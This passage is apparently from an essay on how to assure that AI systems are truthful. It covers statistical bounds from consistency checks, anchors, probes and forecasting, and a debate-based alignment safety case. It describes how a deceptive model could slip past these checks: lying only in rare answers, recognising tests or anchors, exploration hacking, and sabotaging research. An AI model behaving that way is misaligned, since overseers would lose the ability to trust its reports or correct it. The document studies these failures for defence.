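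Ordinary verifiers also make mistakes. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the usual guarantee that if a false claim survives each round with probability at most q, it survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. If q is one half, the chance of surviving ten rounds is below 0.1%. But repetition doesn't help a verifier who falls for the same trick every time, and the paper notes that the conditions for the guarantee don't automatically hold when the verifier is a language model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a human verifier who may reject true answers as well as accept false ones, and it doesn't assume that rounds are independent.

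### What a clean result supports

Without such a tie, a tester can still draw a statistical conclusion. Suppose she makes 3,000 independent random checks and finds no violations. A system that violated the conditions in 0.1% of checks would pass all 3,000 with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 0.1%.

Checks that reuse the same questions may not be independent. Paleka and colleagues' benchmark for 2028 has 3,000 checks built from only 900 questions, so a perfect score would justify a weaker bound than 3,000 independent checks would. If the 3,000 checks were only as informative as 100 independent ones, the bound would rise to about 3%.

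The result also applies only to the mixture of questions she drew from. If 1% of them are about dams, an overall violation rate of 0.1% could still mean violations in 10% of the checks about dams. The result also describes randomly drawn questions, whereas a hostile user can search for questions that produce violations, as Fluri and colleagues did with their chess engine. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a scheme for evidence about AI agents that ties each result to a particular deployment, test suite and distribution, and allows no evidence to transfer from one deployment to another.

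A developer will usually want to claim much more than a low violation rate. Each stronger claim in this table needs a further premise.

| Claim | Extra premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| No violations in 3,000 checks | The tester wrote and scored the checks correctly | Two questions that look equivalent have different correct answers |
| Few violations in use | The checks were independent draws from the questions people will ask, and the system answers them the same way in use | Users ask about other subjects, or the system recognises a test |
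| Few errors | Consistent answers to these questions are mostly true | The system answers from a false but coherent picture |
| No deception | The system reports what it has worked out | It lies in the few answers that are wrong |

More testing of the same kind can strengthen the second claim but can't establish the third, because a system whose answers are false but coherent would pass the extra tests too. The last step is hard because a system that answers 999 questions in 1,000 correctly may have chosen to lie about the other one, which may be the one that matters.

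### Where the missing premises could come from

**Known answers.** Anchors from the same domain are the most direct evidence of accuracy. If a system answers 300 randomly chosen anchors correctly, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar questions is below about 1%. That calculation doesn't use consistency. Consistency becomes useful when it links an anchor to a question that nobody can answer, as when a reliable estimate of the earthquake risk exposed the lie about the dam. A tester with a limited number of anchors should therefore use them to check the consequences of the claims she cares about.

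People can supply anchors only for questions that they can answer. A human simulator answers all of those correctly but gets the questions that fool people wrong. Anchors from an easier domain have the same weakness, and their value can depend on the model. For example, the probes trained on number comparisons detected malicious commands much better in a large Llama model than in a small one. Canavan and colleagues also tried training on a wider range of easy questions, but in preliminary experiments this worked about as well as number comparisons alone. A system that recognises anchors can also answer them honestly and lie elsewhere. Adding a random input hides an anchor from a program, but there is no obvious equivalent in English.

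**Questions that resolve later.** Neither the forecasting system nor the tester needs to know the outcome when the system answers, but the tester needs many outcomes to detect small lies. Suppose events have a 30% chance of happening and a system says 14%. This raises its expected Brier score by (0.30 − 0.14)², or about 0.026. Even if the system told this lie every time and the tester had the honest forecasts for comparison, she would need about 130 resolved questions before the expected gap reached twice its standard error. If the system told this lie only once in a hundred forecasts, its expected average score would rise by less than 0.0003.

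By the time the outcomes are known, people may have acted on the forecasts, and the developer may have replaced the model. Some questions never resolve, so a system could build a good record on the questions that do resolve and mislead people on the rest.

**Evidence from inside the model.** A probe that tracked a model's own assessment could reveal a lie even if every answer was consistent. But testers must first show that the probe tracks that assessment, which usually requires anchors again. Even for their fully unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues used correct answers to decide which end of the scale meant "true". On school maths, probes trained without labels did significantly worse when every solution in the training set was correct than when half were, but about as well or better when every solution was wrong. A tester who couldn't grade the solutions wouldn't know which of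 these mixes she had.

**Knowledge of the training.** If training rewarded honest answers and rewarded nothing else more highly, a developer could argue that the system probably learned to give them. That argument needs evidence that the reward favoured honesty and that the system learned what the reward favoured. A model might avoid trying a highly rewarded strategy so that training doesn't reinforce it, a failure known as exploration hacking. Even a model that learned the intended behaviour might behave differently once deployed.

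Combining these kinds of evidence helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose a probe and a set of anchors each miss 10% of deceptive systems. Together they would miss 1% if their failures were independent, but still 10% if both missed the same systems. That overlap is quite possible if the tester used the anchors to train the probe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI systems that act through physical bodies, warns against pooling evidence without considering such common causes of failure.

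### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one in detail for a system more capable than its overseers. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results.

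The agent learns through a debate game. One player, Alice, breaks an answer into smaller claims, and another, Bob, gives each a probability. A simulated human judge assesses the claims that aren't broken down further. The players can't explore every line of argument, but the game is meant to reach the same result as a vast computation that would explore them all and consult the judge about each. That computation corresponds to the formula in the interactive proof.

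Their case makes four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the game well.
- An agent that plays well gives mostly correct answers.
- Continued training keeps the error rate low while the agent is in use.
- The errors that remain can't cause unacceptable harm.

Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, which is closer to truthfulness, so they don't have to show that there is no deception, the last claim in the table. They don't need to know what the agent believes if its errors are rare enough and each can do only limited damage.

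Consistency plays a small part in this. A dishonest debater might use one term in different senses across claims, so that each claim looks true by itself but the argument is invalid. A judge who sees only the claims at the bottom could miss this. Some debate protocols cross-examine the players and penalise such inconsistencies. The protocol in the sketch doesn't, and the researchers hope a later one will combine the advantages of both.

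Evidence about human judges has the same problem as anchors. Developers could check judgements against known answers in mathematics, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that judges who do well on those questions may not do well on questions whose answers nobody knows.

The last claim depends on how errors are spread across runs as well as how many there are. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions in a run, has an error rate of 0.1%, and would need 20 bad actions to sabotage a project. It would average two bad actions a run, and if errors were independent it would almost never reach 20. But an agent that behaved perfectly in nine runs and took 20 bad actions in the tenth would have the same average. In the sketch, the agent is cut off from outside networks and its datacentre is reset after each run to limit coordination. The final paper is also debated repeatedly, and the company can use it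 only if it passes every time.

Buhl and colleagues say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They regard the lack of a reliable defence against exploration hacking as a major gap.

### Does assurance need formal guarantees?

The best argument for formal guarantees is that a deceptive system can choose where to make its errors. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes results that limit false acceptance for every strategy a prover could use from results that limit average error over a set of tasks. The proofs about separated provers cover every strategy. The bound from 3,000 clean checks limits only average error, so it offers little protection against a system that lies only in rare situations.

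This protection would be most valuable for systems that could do serious harm if they chose to. *Alignment Plausibility* (2026), a proposal for assuring AI in healthcare, divides assurance arguments into three types: that a system can't cause harm, that outside controls prevent it from doing so, or that people can trust it not to. It calls the argument from trust the one the field is least equipped to make. But it recommends that developers give a structured rationale now rather than wait for a proof, and treats the immaturity of the measurements as a reason to adopt that standard sooner.

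Other papers treat formal guarantees as one kind of evidence among several. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends combining them with statistical tests and experience from use. *Trust but Verify* borrows the structure of an interactive proof but claims no formal soundness for its language models. It instead tests whether their verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice. Even the debate sketch needs both a proof that the game approximates the larger computation and empirical evidence that human judges are accurate, which no theorem about the game can establish.

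The demand for proof seems right when a developer claims that no strategy could deceive the overseers, since random testing can't support that claim. It is too strict for low-stakes uses where a known error rate is tolerable. In such uses, a clean consistency record can support a claim about violations, and anchors can support a claim about errors.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a different objection, based on practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case to manage hazards throughout a system's life, whereas many alignment safety cases justify a system after it has been built. Consistency checks suit the first approach fairly well, because testers can keep running them on users' real questions without knowing the correct answers. A contradiction found a year after release would be what Buhl and colleagues call a defeater, a finding that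 undermines part of the case, and the developer would have to explain it or withdraw the claim.
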